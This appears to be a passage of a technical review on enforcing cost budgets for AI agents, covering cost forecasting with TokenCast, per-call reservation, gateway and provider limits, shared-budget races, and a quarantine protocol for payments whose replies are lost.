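TokenCast, their alternative, learns from records of past runs and revises its forecast after each call, without querying a language model. It tracks how much each stretch of work adds to the agent's history. Suppose an agent makes three calls that add 6,000 tokens to its history, then makes ten more. Each of the ten resends those 6,000 tokens, so the first three calls add 60,000 tokens to the token use of the next ten.

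TokenCast describes a stretch by its number of calls *n*, the growth of the input *g*, and a remainder *b*, which is the total cost minus *n* times the input length at the start. When one stretch follows another, the remainder for the two together is

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *n*₂*g*₁.

The last term is the 60,000 tokens in the example. Decision-tree models trained on earlier runs predict these quantities for the remaining work. Another model predicts the remaining cost directly, and a final one uses both forecasts to correct the result. The predictions for a run on SWE-bench Verified take about 33 milliseconds in total.

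Ouyang and colleagues trained and tested the system on 11,712 runs of 240 tasks, using six models. They compared it with the agents' own predictions, a baseline that always guesses the median of past runs, and three methods designed to predict the length of a single reply, which they adapted to whole tasks. These are the average errors for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, in tokens.

| Method | Total cost, before the start | Remaining cost, after each call |
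|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| Best of the three reply-length methods | 157,000 | 115,000 |
| Agent's own prediction | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Before the run starts, TokenCast's error is only a fifth lower than that of the simple guess, and it is still more than half the size of a median run. Across all four sets of tasks and six models, TokenCast had a larger error than the best competing method in 15 of 24 comparisons at this stage. This is a demanding test because the best competitor could be a different method each time, but the result suggests that a task's description contains little information about its cost, however one analyzes it. Once the agent is working, the forecast can use more information, and TokenCast's error after each call was on average 27.8 percent lower than the best competitor's.

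TokenCast gives a central forecast and a range that should contain the actual cost 90 percent of the time, but no upper bound. Ranges given before a run started contained the actual cost 82 percent of the time, and ranges given after each call contained it 91.2 percent of the time. Even if the ranges achieved exactly 90 percent and the misses fell equally on both sides, one run in twenty would cost more than the top of its range. An enforcer with a hard limit therefore still has to check the bound on every call.

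The forecast can help an operator decide when to stop a run. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs of GPT-5.4 under different stopping rules. Under rules based on TokenCast, the runs used 21.3 percent fewer tokens than under a fixed budget, and the same share reached their recorded end. The replay didn't measure whether the agent fixed the bug, and a run can reach its end without doing so. The agents also couldn't adapt to the rules, because the runs were recordings.

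TokenCast's forecasts depend on records of similar work. On types of task missing from its training data, its errors were larger than the agents' own, by 31 percent for predictions at the start of a call and 47 percent for the remaining cost of a task. After it learned from 20 tasks of the new type, its errors were 18 and 15 percent smaller than the agents'. An operator who gives an agent a new kind of work may therefore do better to use the agent's own predictions at first and switch to a learned forecast after a few dozen tasks.

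## Does reserving the maximum before each action work?

No forecast reliably bounds the cost of a whole task, so an enforcer must enforce the budget one action at a time. For a single agent's model calls, it can do this in five steps. As before, *B* is the budget, *S* the total of settled costs, *R* the total of current reservations, *u* the upper bound on the next action's cost, and *c* its actual cost.

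1. Calculate *u* for the exact request that the agent wants to send.
2. If *S* + *R* + *u* is more than *B*, refuse the request. Otherwise, add *u* to *R*.
3. Send the request.
4. When the reply arrives, calculate *c* from the provider's usage report.
5. Subtract *u* from *R* and add *c* to *S*.

The first step has to use the exact request that will be sent. If software adds tool descriptions afterward, the request will be longer than the one the enforcer priced. Automatic retries can also push the cost above the reserved amount, because the provider may charge for every attempt. One attempt at the log summary costs at most 4.2 cents at the original prices. If the software may send it three times, the enforcer has to reserve 12.6 cents or treat each attempt as a new request.

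Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 cents and keeps requesting that summary, which actually costs 1.65 cents each time.

| Rule | Summaries completed | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the maximum, never return the remainder | 2 | 3.30 cents |
| Reserve the maximum, return the remainder | 4 | 6.60 cents |
| Start whenever recorded spending is below 10 cents | 7 | 11.55 cents |

If every cost were known in advance, the enforcer would allow six summaries and spend 9.9 cents. Reservation therefore allows two summaries too few, and checking recorded spending allows one too many.

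### Why the reservation has to last

The "preflight" check in *Agent libOS* performs only the comparison in step 2. It rejects a request that can't fit in the budget but sets no money aside. This is normally enough for an agent that sends one request and waits for the reply, because nothing else can spend the money in the meantime. It isn't enough when the agent makes several calls at once, or when the program crashes after sending a request. The check leaves no record that the request was sent, so after a restart the enforcer could allow the same money to be spent again.

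*Agent libOS* avoids this by writing the reservation to a database before it contacts the provider. If the program crashes, the unsettled amount still counts against the budget after a restart. The system also rechecks the agent's permissions immediately before sending the request. If there is a usage measurement, it charges the measured amount. If it is certain that the request never started, it releases the reservation. If the request may have gone out and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reservation. In the example, it would charge 4.2 cents for a summary that probably cost 1.65, which wastes some of the budget but can't break the limit.

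However, these reservations aren't a spending limit. *Agent libOS* reserves one call and a maximum number of tokens for each logical request, which can involve several attempts to reach the provider. Its counters therefore don't match the number of attempts or the provider's bill. To set a limit in dollars, an operator would have to price each attempt separately.

### What checking afterward achieves

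An enforcer that checks only after each action can still stop a runaway agent. With a $500 budget and calls costing at most $3 each, it would have kept the accounting agent's bill below $503. But it can overshoot by a lot when one action is large compared with the budget. Ye and Tan's enforcer halted an agent at 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000. If it checked after every action, the last one must have used at least 16,000 tokens.

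A caller doesn't need to know how many tokens a call is using if it has already reserved enough for the longest permitted reply. Ye and Tan, however, expect a hard limit within a call to require new features from providers, because their system learns a call's token use only after the call returns. They therefore describe the system's main value as protection over many calls.

The same experiment produced zero "conservation violations" in 50 trials, meaning that when the system divided a budget among three agents, their shares never added up to more than the whole. An agent could still use more than its share, as the 56,000-token agent did.

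Their best-known result is that pairs of programming agents used 90 percent fewer tokens when they had limits. The saving could have come from the 50,000-token cap, the tighter limit on rounds of revision, or the messages about the remaining budget.

The published figures rule out the token cap as a cause. The 70 limited runs used 3,461 tokens on average, with a variance of 10.1 million. A single run at the 50,000-token cap would have raised the variance to at least 31 million, so no run reached it. Given the reported variance, the largest possible run was about 30,000 tokens.

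The effects of the round limit and the messages are harder to separate. Limited pairs averaged 4.5 model calls instead of 9 and used about a fifth as many tokens per call. The budget messages may have shortened the replies, but the round limit would also lower the average per call, because later calls in a run resend more history. The unlimited runs had a standard deviation of about 73,000 tokens, twice their mean, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the difference. To find the cause, Ye and Tan would have needed one group with only the round limit and another with only the messages. The limited pairs did save tokens, but this isn't evidence about enforcing a token budget, because the enforcer never had to act on one.

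### Khan's comparison

Khan tested enforcement more directly by giving an agent a retry loop from the incident catalog and a budget of 2 cents. With Claude Sonnet 4, five existing set-ups all overshot the budget in 30 of 30 runs, while Khan's reservation system overshot it in none.

Three of the five set-ups used LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are frameworks for building agents, and limited the number of steps but not the cost of each step. Khan included them because developers use step limits as a substitute for spending limits. The other two tracked spending, but only after each call. They were LangGraph with an added cost monitor and LiteLLM, a gateway (a server that passes requests on to model providers).

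A second test shows the effect of this difference. It used a budget of $0.0054 and ran each combination ten times. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the budget.

| Set-up | What it limits | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Steps | 118 | 881 | 606 |
| CrewAI | Steps | 80 | 1,395 | No completed runs |
| AutoGen | Steps | 32 | 908 | 172 |
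| LangGraph with cost monitor | Recorded cost | 116 | 168 | 113 |
| LiteLLM | Recorded cost | 105 | 168 | 113 |
| Khan's reservation system | Maximum cost | 12 | 0 | 34 |

With the same four-turn limit, AutoGen stayed well within budget on one model and spent nine times the budget on another. The two set-ups that tracked money did much better because each stopped after the call that went over budget.

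The zero in the last row means there were no overshoots, but it doesn't show whether the agent got any work done. With Claude Haiku, the reservation system stayed within budget by refusing the first call, so the agent did nothing. In a separate set of runs, an agent on the same model with no cap stopped by itself after three steps, having spent 66 percent of the same budget.

### How strong is the evidence?

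The 30-to-0 result is also weaker than it looks because the runs were nearly identical. Khan set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to zero. Thirty independent runs without an overshoot would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below about 10 percent, but these runs are closer to a single observation. Khan acknowledges this and doesn't rest the conclusion on the very small p-value that comes from treating the runs as independent.

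Better evidence comes from 160 runs on two models at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, which produced no overshoots and no wrongful refusals. If all the runs were independent, the true overshoot rate would be below about 2 percent with 95 percent confidence. If a quarter of the runs were at temperature 0, leaving them out raises that upper bound to about 2.5 percent.

The comparison in step 2 keeps the total within the budget as long as every *u* is a true upper bound, so a test can only reveal a bad estimate. Khan tested only retry loops, so the results don't show how well the estimator works for long documents, images or agents that explore many plans at once. This is the main uncertainty, and even a much larger number of similar runs wouldn't resolve it.

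The programming language made no difference for a single agent. Khan's system is a library for Rust, whose compiler can reject a program that tries to spend the same budget twice. A four-line Python counter using the same estimator also had no overshoots in 30 runs. In another of Khan's tests, Ye and Tan's software refused calls before sending them and also had no overshoots. But the earlier Python simulation with the cruder estimator spent 168 percent of the budget on Claude Haiku and 153 percent on Llama. An operator running one agent therefore needs a sound estimate and a check before each call, and neither requires special software. The compiler's checks matter more when several agents share a budget, which the next section covers.

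### Who has to make the assumptions true?

The guarantee behind these results depends on the five conditions listed earlier, and different people control them.

| Condition | Who has to ensure it |
|---|---|
| The estimate covers every input token on the bill | The operator, by testing the estimator on each provider and model |
| The reply stays within the requested maximum | The provider |
| Prices don't rise during the session | The provider; the operator has to keep the enforcer's price list current |
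| The charge used at settlement is no lower than the real one | The provider, by reporting usage correctly; the operator can compare reports with the bill |
| The budget is small enough for the computer's arithmetic | The developer |

The arithmetic condition is easy to meet. Khan counts in thousandths of a cent and allows budgets of up to about $92 trillion. The other four conditions all depend partly on the provider.

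Never returning unused money would remove the settlement condition, but in the 10-cent example it would cut the number of summaries from four to two.

Khan proves the result for an abstract model of the bookkeeping but does not prove that the compiled program always behaves like that model. A more likely failure in practice is that a developer adds a new AI model call and forgets to send it through the enforcer, in which case the proof does not cover that call.

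### The price in refused work

Khan also tried the system in Rig, a Rust framework that developers already use for real agents. Connecting the two took about 40 lines of code. The agent had 40 separate tasks, a budget of $0.05 and a maximum of 100 output tokens per call. It completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the enforcer refused the other 18. Without a limit, all 40 would have cost about $0.073.

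Most of those refusals were unavoidable. At an average of 0.18 cents a task, $0.05 pays for about 27 tasks, so any enforcer would have had to refuse 13. Reservation caused roughly five more refusals, because the system reserved 5.64 times the actual cost, or about 1.04 cents a task, and only 0.96 cents remained after the twenty-second task. If it had reserved 2.11 times the actual cost, the median for Khan's adaptive estimator, the same budget would have covered about 26 tasks.

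When an agent waits for each reply before making its next call, the money left at the first refusal is always less than the reservation that didn't fit. A loose estimate therefore does little harm when each reservation is small compared with the whole budget. With 10 cents, the agent writing log summaries completes four of a possible six. With $10, it completes 604 of a possible 606, although each reservation is still about 2.5 times the actual cost.

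The loss can be serious for a reasoning model, whose reply alone may need a $1.25 reservation. The enforcer could then leave a quarter of a $5 budget unspent. Calls that run at the same time also tie up one reservation each. Khan's 40 tasks were independent, so refusing one didn't waste the money already spent on the others, but refusing a call that is one step in a larger task can waste the money spent on earlier steps.

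An operator can try to spend the leftover money on requests with a shorter maximum reply or a cheaper model, but the agent may then get a worse answer.

### Enforcing the limit in the agent's code

An enforcer can run in the software around the agent, in a gateway, or on the model provider's systems. Its location determines which costs it can measure.

Microsoft's TokenOps is an open-source enforcer that runs in the agent's own software. Developers wrap it around the functions that call models and tools, and it labels every call with the run it belongs to. A run is one task from its first model call to its last, including any work by other agents. TokenOps can therefore add up a task's cost across several providers, which a cap on one provider's account can't do.

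Before each call, the wrapper checks the run's spending against a set of rules. At about 80 percent of the budget, it can switch to a cheaper model, shorten the prompt and tell the agent to answer with what it already has. If the next call's maximum cost would exceed the remaining budget, the wrapper lowers the call's output limit or stops the run. After stopping a run, it refuses all further calls until a person restarts the run. No language model takes part in these decisions, because Microsoft doesn't want the agent to decide whether to stop itself.

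By default, though, the wrapper reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared record just after each call. This is fast, but the local copy can be out of date when a run is spread over several processes, so an operator who needs a hard limit on such a run shouldn't rely on the default. A stricter setting reads the shared record before every call, which adds a network round trip. Microsoft found a more basic version of the problem during testing, when two agents in separate processes each kept their own count and could together spend twice a $2 budget.

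In Microsoft's 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents with no cost control to 1.4 cents, and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. The system combines ten rules, some of which make calls cheaper instead of refusing them, so the trials don't show how much the check on the next call's maximum cost contributed. Microsoft reported cost and completion but not whether the answers were right, which it says a cost limit can't determine.

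A wrapper can cover tool fees as well as model calls, but it misses any call that the developer didn't wrap. If the agent can run its own programs and has access to the provider's key, one of those programs could call the model directly.

### Enforcing it in a gateway

A gateway is harder to leave out by accident, because one server can handle the requests of every agent in a company. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends enforcing budgets at a gateway, outside the agent's control loop, so that a manipulated prompt can't get around them. It also advises checking limits before each call and setting separate ones for a reasoning cycle, a task and a day.

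Some gateways check past spending but not the cost of the next request. Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) introduced dollar budgets that block requests once spending exceeds the limit. This helps against prolonged runaway spending, but according to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, a burst of simultaneous requests can exceed the limit because the gateway records the cost of each request after it finishes. Cloudflare also describes its cost figures as best-effort estimates and refers customers to the provider for exact amounts.

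Khan tested a version of LiteLLM, a widely available gateway, that checked spending only after each call. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the gateway now reserves a request's estimated maximum cost by default, rejects the request if the reservation doesn't fit within the budget, and replaces the reservation with the actual cost afterward. This is the five-step algorithm, so Khan's result for LiteLLM no longer describes its normal behavior.

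The same documentation lists several gaps. LiteLLM can't reserve money for requests that have no token price, such as some image and audio requests, so it relies on recorded spending instead. It also can't price a batch job in advance, because the operator submits a reference to a file of prompts rather than the prompts. The gateway releases its reservation when it receives the response to the submission and records the real cost only when the job finishes. An agent could therefore start a batch that costs more than its whole remaining budget.

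Other gaps come from how the gateway stores its spending totals. LiteLLM keeps current totals in Redis, a data store that its servers share. If Redis restarts from an old copy, the total can drop below what the agent has spent, and the agent may be able to exceed its limit until the gateway corrects the figure. With an optional setting, the gateway checks the total against the main database and refuses requests when it can't confirm the total from either source. If the operator hasn't connected a database, the gateway's overall budget blocks nothing, and the only sign is a warning in the log at startup.

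The way an operator grants access can also leave spending outside a budget. In LiteLLM's *Model Access Group Budgets*, several models share one budget, but a request counts toward it only if the caller's permissions list that group. A key with permission to use every model can call the same models without drawing on the group's budget, though its spending still counts toward any budget on the key, user or team.

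Microsoft argues that gateways track the wrong thing by counting spending per key, since one run may use several keys and providers. This applies less to LiteLLM now that it offers a dollar cap for each agent session, which works only if every call carries the session's identifier. But it still can't count a fee that the agent pays to a tool without going through the gateway.

### Enforcing it at the provider

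Software on the customer's side can't bypass a limit that the provider enforces, so Khan considers a provider's cap on reply length or account spending stronger than any check in the agent's code. But an account cap can't divide a budget among the agents in one session or add up spending across several providers. Microsoft also objects that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway agent, because the total is known only after the run has finished. This problem is less serious if the provider updates its count quickly.

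Khan recommends using the provider's cap as an outer limit and running a separate enforcer for each agent within it. With a $10 budget for a run and a $200 cap on the account, an agent that got around its own enforcer could still waste $200. The accounting agent spent more than $800 a minute, so it would have reached that cap in about 15 seconds. The outer limit would have helped only if the provider's count was nearly up to date.

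## What happens when agents share a budget or a reply is lost?

Agents that work together on a task often share one budget, and a sound cost estimate for each call is then not enough to prevent overspending. Two agents can spend the same money at the same time. An enforcer can also reclaim the money set aside for an action that seems to have failed but later goes through.

### Three agents and one balance

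Khan reproduced the first problem with three agents, each about to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. They shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call was estimated to cost 31 units and actually cost 23.

The program checked that the estimate fitted the remaining budget, made the call, and recorded the cost when the reply arrived. This is safe for a single agent that waits for each reply. With three agents sharing a budget of 60 units, the program checks the first agent's estimate of 31 against the full budget and makes the call. While that agent waits for its reply, no cost has been recorded, so the program also checks the second and third agents' estimates of 31 against the full 60. All three calls go ahead and cost 69 units in total, which exceeds the budget even though no call overruns its estimate.

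Khan also found that the same code overshot a budget of 50 units but not budgets of 69 or 100, because three calls together cost exactly 69. A developer who tested it only with a budget of 69 or more would not see the overshoot.

An atomic reservation solves this by checking the budget and setting the money aside in one step that no other agent can interrupt. Programmers usually build it with a lock, which makes other agents wait. An agent needs to hold the lock only while it reserves or settles, so calls that have passed the check can still run at the same time. Alternatively, the program can divide the budget beforehand and let each agent check only its own share.

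| How the agents use the budget | Budget | Calls admitted | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, with the check separate from the recording | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared, with atomic reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Divided into three shares of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided into three shares of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Each result was the same in all 30 trials, though with the model's temperature at zero the trials were nearly identical.

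With atomic reservation, the first agent set aside 31 of the 60 units, and the remaining 29 were too few for another call. Khan's program refused the other two agents outright. If it had made them wait, a second call would have fitted once the first settled, because 37 units were then free, but the third would still have failed with only 14 left. Dividing the budget did worse. No agent could make a call, because each share of 20 units was less than the estimate of 31.

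### Passing a budget down

An agent that delegates work can give each helper part of its own budget. As an earlier section explained, the whole group stays within the original limit if every agent obeys one conservation rule:

*p* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *B*.

Here *B* is the parent's budget, *p* is the parent's own spending, including its current reservations, and each *b* is one child's budget. Suppose a coordinator has $10 and gives $5 to a researcher and $3 to a writer, leaving only $2 for its own spending. If the researcher passes $4 to a helper, the researcher keeps $1, and the group's limit is still $10.

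The conservation rule matters most when agents can keep creating work for each other. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. That system had no budget, but a new $1 budget for every request wouldn't have stopped the loop either, because each request could have stayed within it. Under the rule, the sender has to pay for each request from what it has left, so the loop ends when the money runs out.

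A parent agent can divide its budget among its children equally, in proportion to the expected work, or by asking them what they need. Ye and Tan also return unused budget to a common pool, so the amount available for new work is the reserve plus *b* − *c* for every child that has finished, where *b* is the child's share and *c* is what it spent. Budget that an efficient child leaves unused can then go to one that needs more. But if a child exceeds its share, *b* − *c* is negative and the pool shrinks. In the test described earlier, one agent exceeded its share by 16,000 tokens, more than a reserve of 15 percent of the group's 100,000 tokens could have covered. Each child therefore still needs a hard limit.

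Agents can also merge budgets, for example when a reviewer combines the work of two researchers. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, warn against just adding the reported balances. If both reports include the same $4, the reviewer ends up with $8 when only $4 exists. Their system tracks where each unit came from. It combines budgets only if they don't overlap, and it closes the old ones in the same step. When they deliberately let their model accept outdated records and skip the overlap check, four units of budget became eight.

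### Catching double use before the program runs

A lock works only if every part of the program uses it. In the bug reports Khan collected, the fixes that maintainers post for this kind of race add the lock that the original developer left out. Khan's Rust library instead makes the mistake a compile error, so a program that contains it never runs.

The library represents a budget as an affine value, which a program can use at most once and can't copy. Spending from a budget consumes it and produces a new, smaller one. Splitting a budget consumes it and produces two child budgets. Khan wrote the three-agent race in Rust in three ways: handing one budget to two agents, copying a budget, and using a budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three.

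If a program drops a budget without spending it, the agents can no longer use that money. The limit still holds because the mistake can only lead to underspending.

The compiler tracks who holds a budget, but not what a call costs. The comparison with the estimate still happens while the program runs, and a correctly locked Python program stayed within budget just as reliably. The types also can't stop code that has permission to create budgets from creating too many, and they protect only a single running program. Two programs that each start with a $2 budget can spend a total of $4, which is the same fault Microsoft found in its own enforcer. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalog is written in Rust.

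Khan combined types and locks by having four agents in the Rig framework share a locked pool of 5 cents, with reservations that the program couldn't copy. The agents spent only 4 cents in total, but their calls were split unevenly (11, 4, 6 and 2) because the pool served whichever agent asked first. An operator who wants a fair split has to add a rule for it.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* describes a static check that works on the plan instead of the code. Before the first model call, it applies the conservation rule to every planned agent and rejects any plan that allocates more than the parent has. Each budget has six parts, including steps, calls, tokens and seconds, and the allocation must fit within every part. In the paper's example, a coordinator with 30 steps and 100 calls gives all of them to its three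 workers. The check on the workers' budgets passes, but under the full rule the coordinator could not take any steps itself.

A static check is useful because it catches a bad plan before the agents spend anything. The same system's checks during the run take less than a millionth of a second each, so speed is not a reason to prefer the static check. Its guarantee holds only if every tool call has a known, fixed cost. If costs vary, the proof covers only the expected total, and any single run can exceed the budget. The agents therefore still need atomic reservation when they carry out a plan that passes the check.

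### A payment that completes late

A parent agent can safely take back a child agent's unused money only when nothing the child started can still cost anything. Zhu and Wang show how a lost reply leads to a mistake here.

A coordinator has authorization for two payments and gives workers A and B one unit each, enough for one payment. B makes its payment. A reserves its unit and sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives. After a timeout, the controlling software treats A as failed and returns its unit to the coordinator. B then uses that unit for another payment. When A's original payment completes, the agents have made three payments when only two were authorized.

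When a request to the payment service times out, it may never have arrived, or the service may have acted on it and the reply may be late. The controller can't tell which happened. Refunding the amount to the budget is safe only if the service never acted on the request. Otherwise, the agents could spend the same money again and exceed the limit. A longer timeout makes this error less likely but can't rule it out.

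Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The key would stop A's payment from going through twice, but B's second payment is a different payment with its own key, so the service would accept it. Preventing the third payment is better than asking for it back, because a refund can fail or cost money, and some payments can't be reversed.

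### Holding the money until there is evidence

Zhu and Wang's five-step protocol sends every payment through a gateway, a server that is the agents' only route to the payment service.

1. **Reserve the money in a database.** Before contacting the gateway, the enforcer saves the payment's details and maximum charge, and moves that amount from *available* to *reserved*. If the program crashes at this point, it can release the money after a restart, because the record proves that nobody could have sent the request.
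2. **Give the payment one permanent key.** The enforcer calculates the key from the payment's details, its recipient and the piece of budget that covers it. Every retry uses the same key, and the gateway answers a repeat with the stored result instead of paying again.
3. **Quarantine the money, then send.** In a single database update, the enforcer moves the money from *reserved* to *quarantined* and signs a permit for the payment. Only then does it send the request. The gateway accepts no new payment without a permit.
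4. **If no reply comes, ask.** The enforcer queries the gateway using the key. The money stays in quarantine however long this takes.
5. **Settle only on evidence.** A signed receipt moves the actual charge to *committed* and returns the rest. A signed certificate that the payment did not and cannot happen returns the full amount.

The third step updates the database before sending the request because, in the reverse order, a crash between the two could let a payment go through with no money set aside for it. With the update first, a crash can leave money in quarantine for a payment the program never sent, which wastes part of the budget but can't push spending over the limit.

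The certificate has to cover the future as well as the past, since a request that hasn't arrived may still be on its way. The gateway therefore first sets up a fence, a rule that rejects any new request made under the old version of the budget. It can then certify that a payment it never accepted will never happen. A fence doesn't cancel a payment that the gateway accepted earlier, so the fence alone doesn't justify releasing the money.

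If no evidence arrives, an administrator can write the money off as *forfeited*, which makes it permanently unusable even if a receipt turns up later. *Agent libOS*, described earlier, also charges the full reservation when it can't tell whether a request went out. Quarantine adds a way to recover the money if evidence arrives.

The table follows the two workers' budget under this protocol.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed |
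|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one unit each | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B's payment settles | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A reserves its unit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A's request goes out and the reply is lost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The timeout expires | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A's receipt arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

B can't make a second payment at any point after A reserves its unit, because nothing is available.

### Two things to conserve

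Every row of the table adds up to two, as Zhu and Wang's first equation requires:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Money is in transit after one agent has given it up and before another has accepted it. The equation ensures that the agents' records never create or lose budget.

But the records also balance in the faulty version. After the refund, they show one unit committed and one available, and after B's second payment they show two committed. The total is two throughout, while the agents make three payments. The second condition therefore compares the records with what happened outside. Every payment that the gateway observes must match exactly one recorded operation, no operation may cover two payments, and

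actual charges of settled payments + maximum charges of uncertain payments ≤ *B*.

Forfeited money counts here at its maximum charge. In the faulty version, the refund released the unit set aside for A's late payment, so that payment has no money behind it and the second condition fails.

### What the guarantee rests on

Zhu and Wang prove both results under nine assumptions. The first equation needs only three, which amount to unforgeable budgets, database updates that either happen completely or not at all, and decisions that nobody can make twice. The second condition also depends on what happens outside the database. The gateway has to recognize different requests for the same payment, enforce its fences, keep every charge within the reserved maximum, and issue complete and accurate receipts. The agents must also have no other way to pay, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that holds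 a company card number.

An operator can't add these features to someone else's payment service. If a service issues receipts but can't certify that a payment will never happen, the protocol still avoids unsafe refunds, but some money may stay in quarantine forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the operator can trust that its internal records balance but can't conclude anything about real spending.

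Zhu and Wang tested the design with a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a small model. With two units and two agents, the model has 16,592 distinct states, and none breaks the rules. When they changed the model to allow refunds after a timeout, the checker quickly found a sequence that released money unsafely. A second version of the model, written in JavaScript, reached the same number of states.

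Zhu and Wang also ran ten test cases on real databases and killed the processes nine times at the most awkward moments, such as after a payment had gone through but before the reply arrived. A separately written checker found no violations in the records, and it caught the faulty refund rule when they added it. The tests used no live language model or payment provider, and they didn't cover moving money between databases or combining budgets, which Zhu and Wang checked only in models. The results are stronger evidence for the protocol's logic than for any particular product built on it.

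### Agents that can't reach each other

Atomic reservation requires all agents' requests to go through one place. A network partition, a failure in which agents keep running but can't exchange messages, can leave them without that shared place. Zhu and Wang prove that during a partition, any protocol that lets either side spend the same remaining unit of the budget risks both sides spending it.

Suppose agents P and Q both know that one unit of their shared budget is left when the connection between them fails, and the rules must let either agent spend it without waiting. If only one agent receives a request, it has to approve it. If both receive requests, each has the same information as it would if it were the only one, so both approve, and together they spend two units when only one was left.

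Random choices don't solve this. If each agent approved half the time, both would approve in a quarter of such cases, and the unit would often go unused when only one agent needed it. If both approve, the mistake can also be hard to detect afterward, because each agent lowers its copy of the balance from 1 to 0 and the two copies match when the connection returns.

Sharing a budget among agents requires a tradeoff. A central coordinator lets any agent draw on the whole budget, but an agent that can't reach the coordinator has to stop. If the operator divides the budget in advance, each agent can keep working alone, but only with its own share.

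Dividing a budget among agents can leave much of it unused. If ten agents get equal shares and all the work goes to one of them, that agent can't use 90 percent of the money. Even when the work is spread evenly, each agent may be left with too little for its next reservation. In the earlier example, an agent with 10 cents completed four log summaries, so ten such agents would complete 40. If they shared the dollar and waited for each other's reservations to settle, they would complete 59.

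Operators can reduce the waste by matching each agent's share to its expected work and by moving money while the agents are still connected. Zhu and Wang's transfers follow the same principle as their payments. The sender gives up the money first, and neither side can spend it until a single shared record marks the transfer as accepted or canceled. If the connection fails before then, the money stays in transit, because a timeout counts as neither.

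Khan sketches, but has not built, another arrangement in which a central service leases parts of a budget to separate programs. An expired lease raises the same problem as a timeout. The service can stop the program from starting new payments, but it can't assume the earlier ones failed.

Zhu and Wang credit the idea of dividing a limit in advance to earlier database research. The Escrow Transactional Method sets aside part of a quantity for each unfinished transaction, so many can run at once without breaking a numerical limit. Bounded counters divide the right to lower a shared number among several copies of a database. A copy that holds three of ten rights can lower the number by three while disconnected, and it needs to contact another copy only to get more. Zhu and Wang extend this work by tying each piece of an agent's budget to a particular outside payment until the outcome is known,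 because a counter alone can end at a valid number even though a payment has gone through twice.

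## How late and incomplete are the meters?

Zhu and Wang's protocol settles a payment only when a signed receipt or certificate arrives. Most services provide weaker evidence, and some provide it late. A model provider normally reports usage with each reply, but a cloud company may take a day to show what a rented server cost. Until then, the enforcer is working from an old total, and the agent can keep spending.

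### Three figures for one action

Three figures can describe an action's cost: the usage the provider reports with its reply, the charge on the later bill, and the resources the action actually used. They normally agree, as they did for the log summary, which cost 1.65 cents at its original prices.

Suppose instead that the caller cancels the reply after receiving 200 tokens and the final usage report never comes. The provider may have generated more tokens before the cancellation took effect, so the caller knows only that the call used between 1.5 and 4.2 cents' worth of tokens. A complete reply can also lack a usage figure, for example if software between the caller and the provider drops it. A program that treats the missing figure as zero records the call as free. In both cases, the safe entry is the full reservation of 4.2 cents.

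Retries can make the bill larger than the usage report. If the software sends a request three times and receives only the third reply, the usage report will show 1.65 cents, but the provider may charge 4.95. Rounding can also matter when charges are small. A service that rounded each summary up to 2 cents would bill $20 for a thousand of them, while the caller's ledger showed $16.50. If a provider raises its prices by 10 percent and the operator keeps the old price list, the bill will be 10 percent above the ledger even though every token count is right.

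A provider's own records can also disagree. AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* warns that the two may show different spending because of rounding and different refresh times. The invoice determines what the customer owes, but it is a poor record of usage because discounts and refunds lower the bill without changing how much was used.

### Charges that continue after the action

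A request to rent a server returns quickly, but the charges build up until someone deletes the server. The cost of the request therefore has no upper bound unless something outside the agent ends the rental. If a server costs $2 an hour and an independent timer deletes it after six hours, the enforcer can reserve $12 at the start, plus the cost of any storage that outlasts the server. The agent has to pass the admission test again to keep the server longer.

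Stopping a server or database may not stop its charges. According to AWS's *Create a spend limit in AWS Settings*, when AWS stops an expensive database under one of its cost controls, the customer still pays for storage, and the database restarts automatically after seven days. AWS stops it again if the spending limit is still at risk.

Other software can also undo a stop. An AWS auto-scaling group keeps a chosen number of servers running, so if a budget rule stops one of them, the group restarts or replaces it. AWS's *Best practices for AWS Budgets* tells customers to add a second rule that removes the group's permission to do this.

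### What a late reading can cost

An enforcer that stops work partway needs a margin below *B*, and a late meter makes that margin larger. Let *r* be the fastest rate at which the agent can spend, *D* the longest a charge can take to appear in the report, and *T* the time it takes to stop all charges. The report leaves out at most the last *D* hours of charges, and the shutdown takes up to *T* more, so the final total can exceed the last reading that let the agent continue by at most

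*r* × (*D* + *T*).

This amount is the exposure, and the enforcer has to start the shutdown once the reported total reaches *B* minus the exposure.

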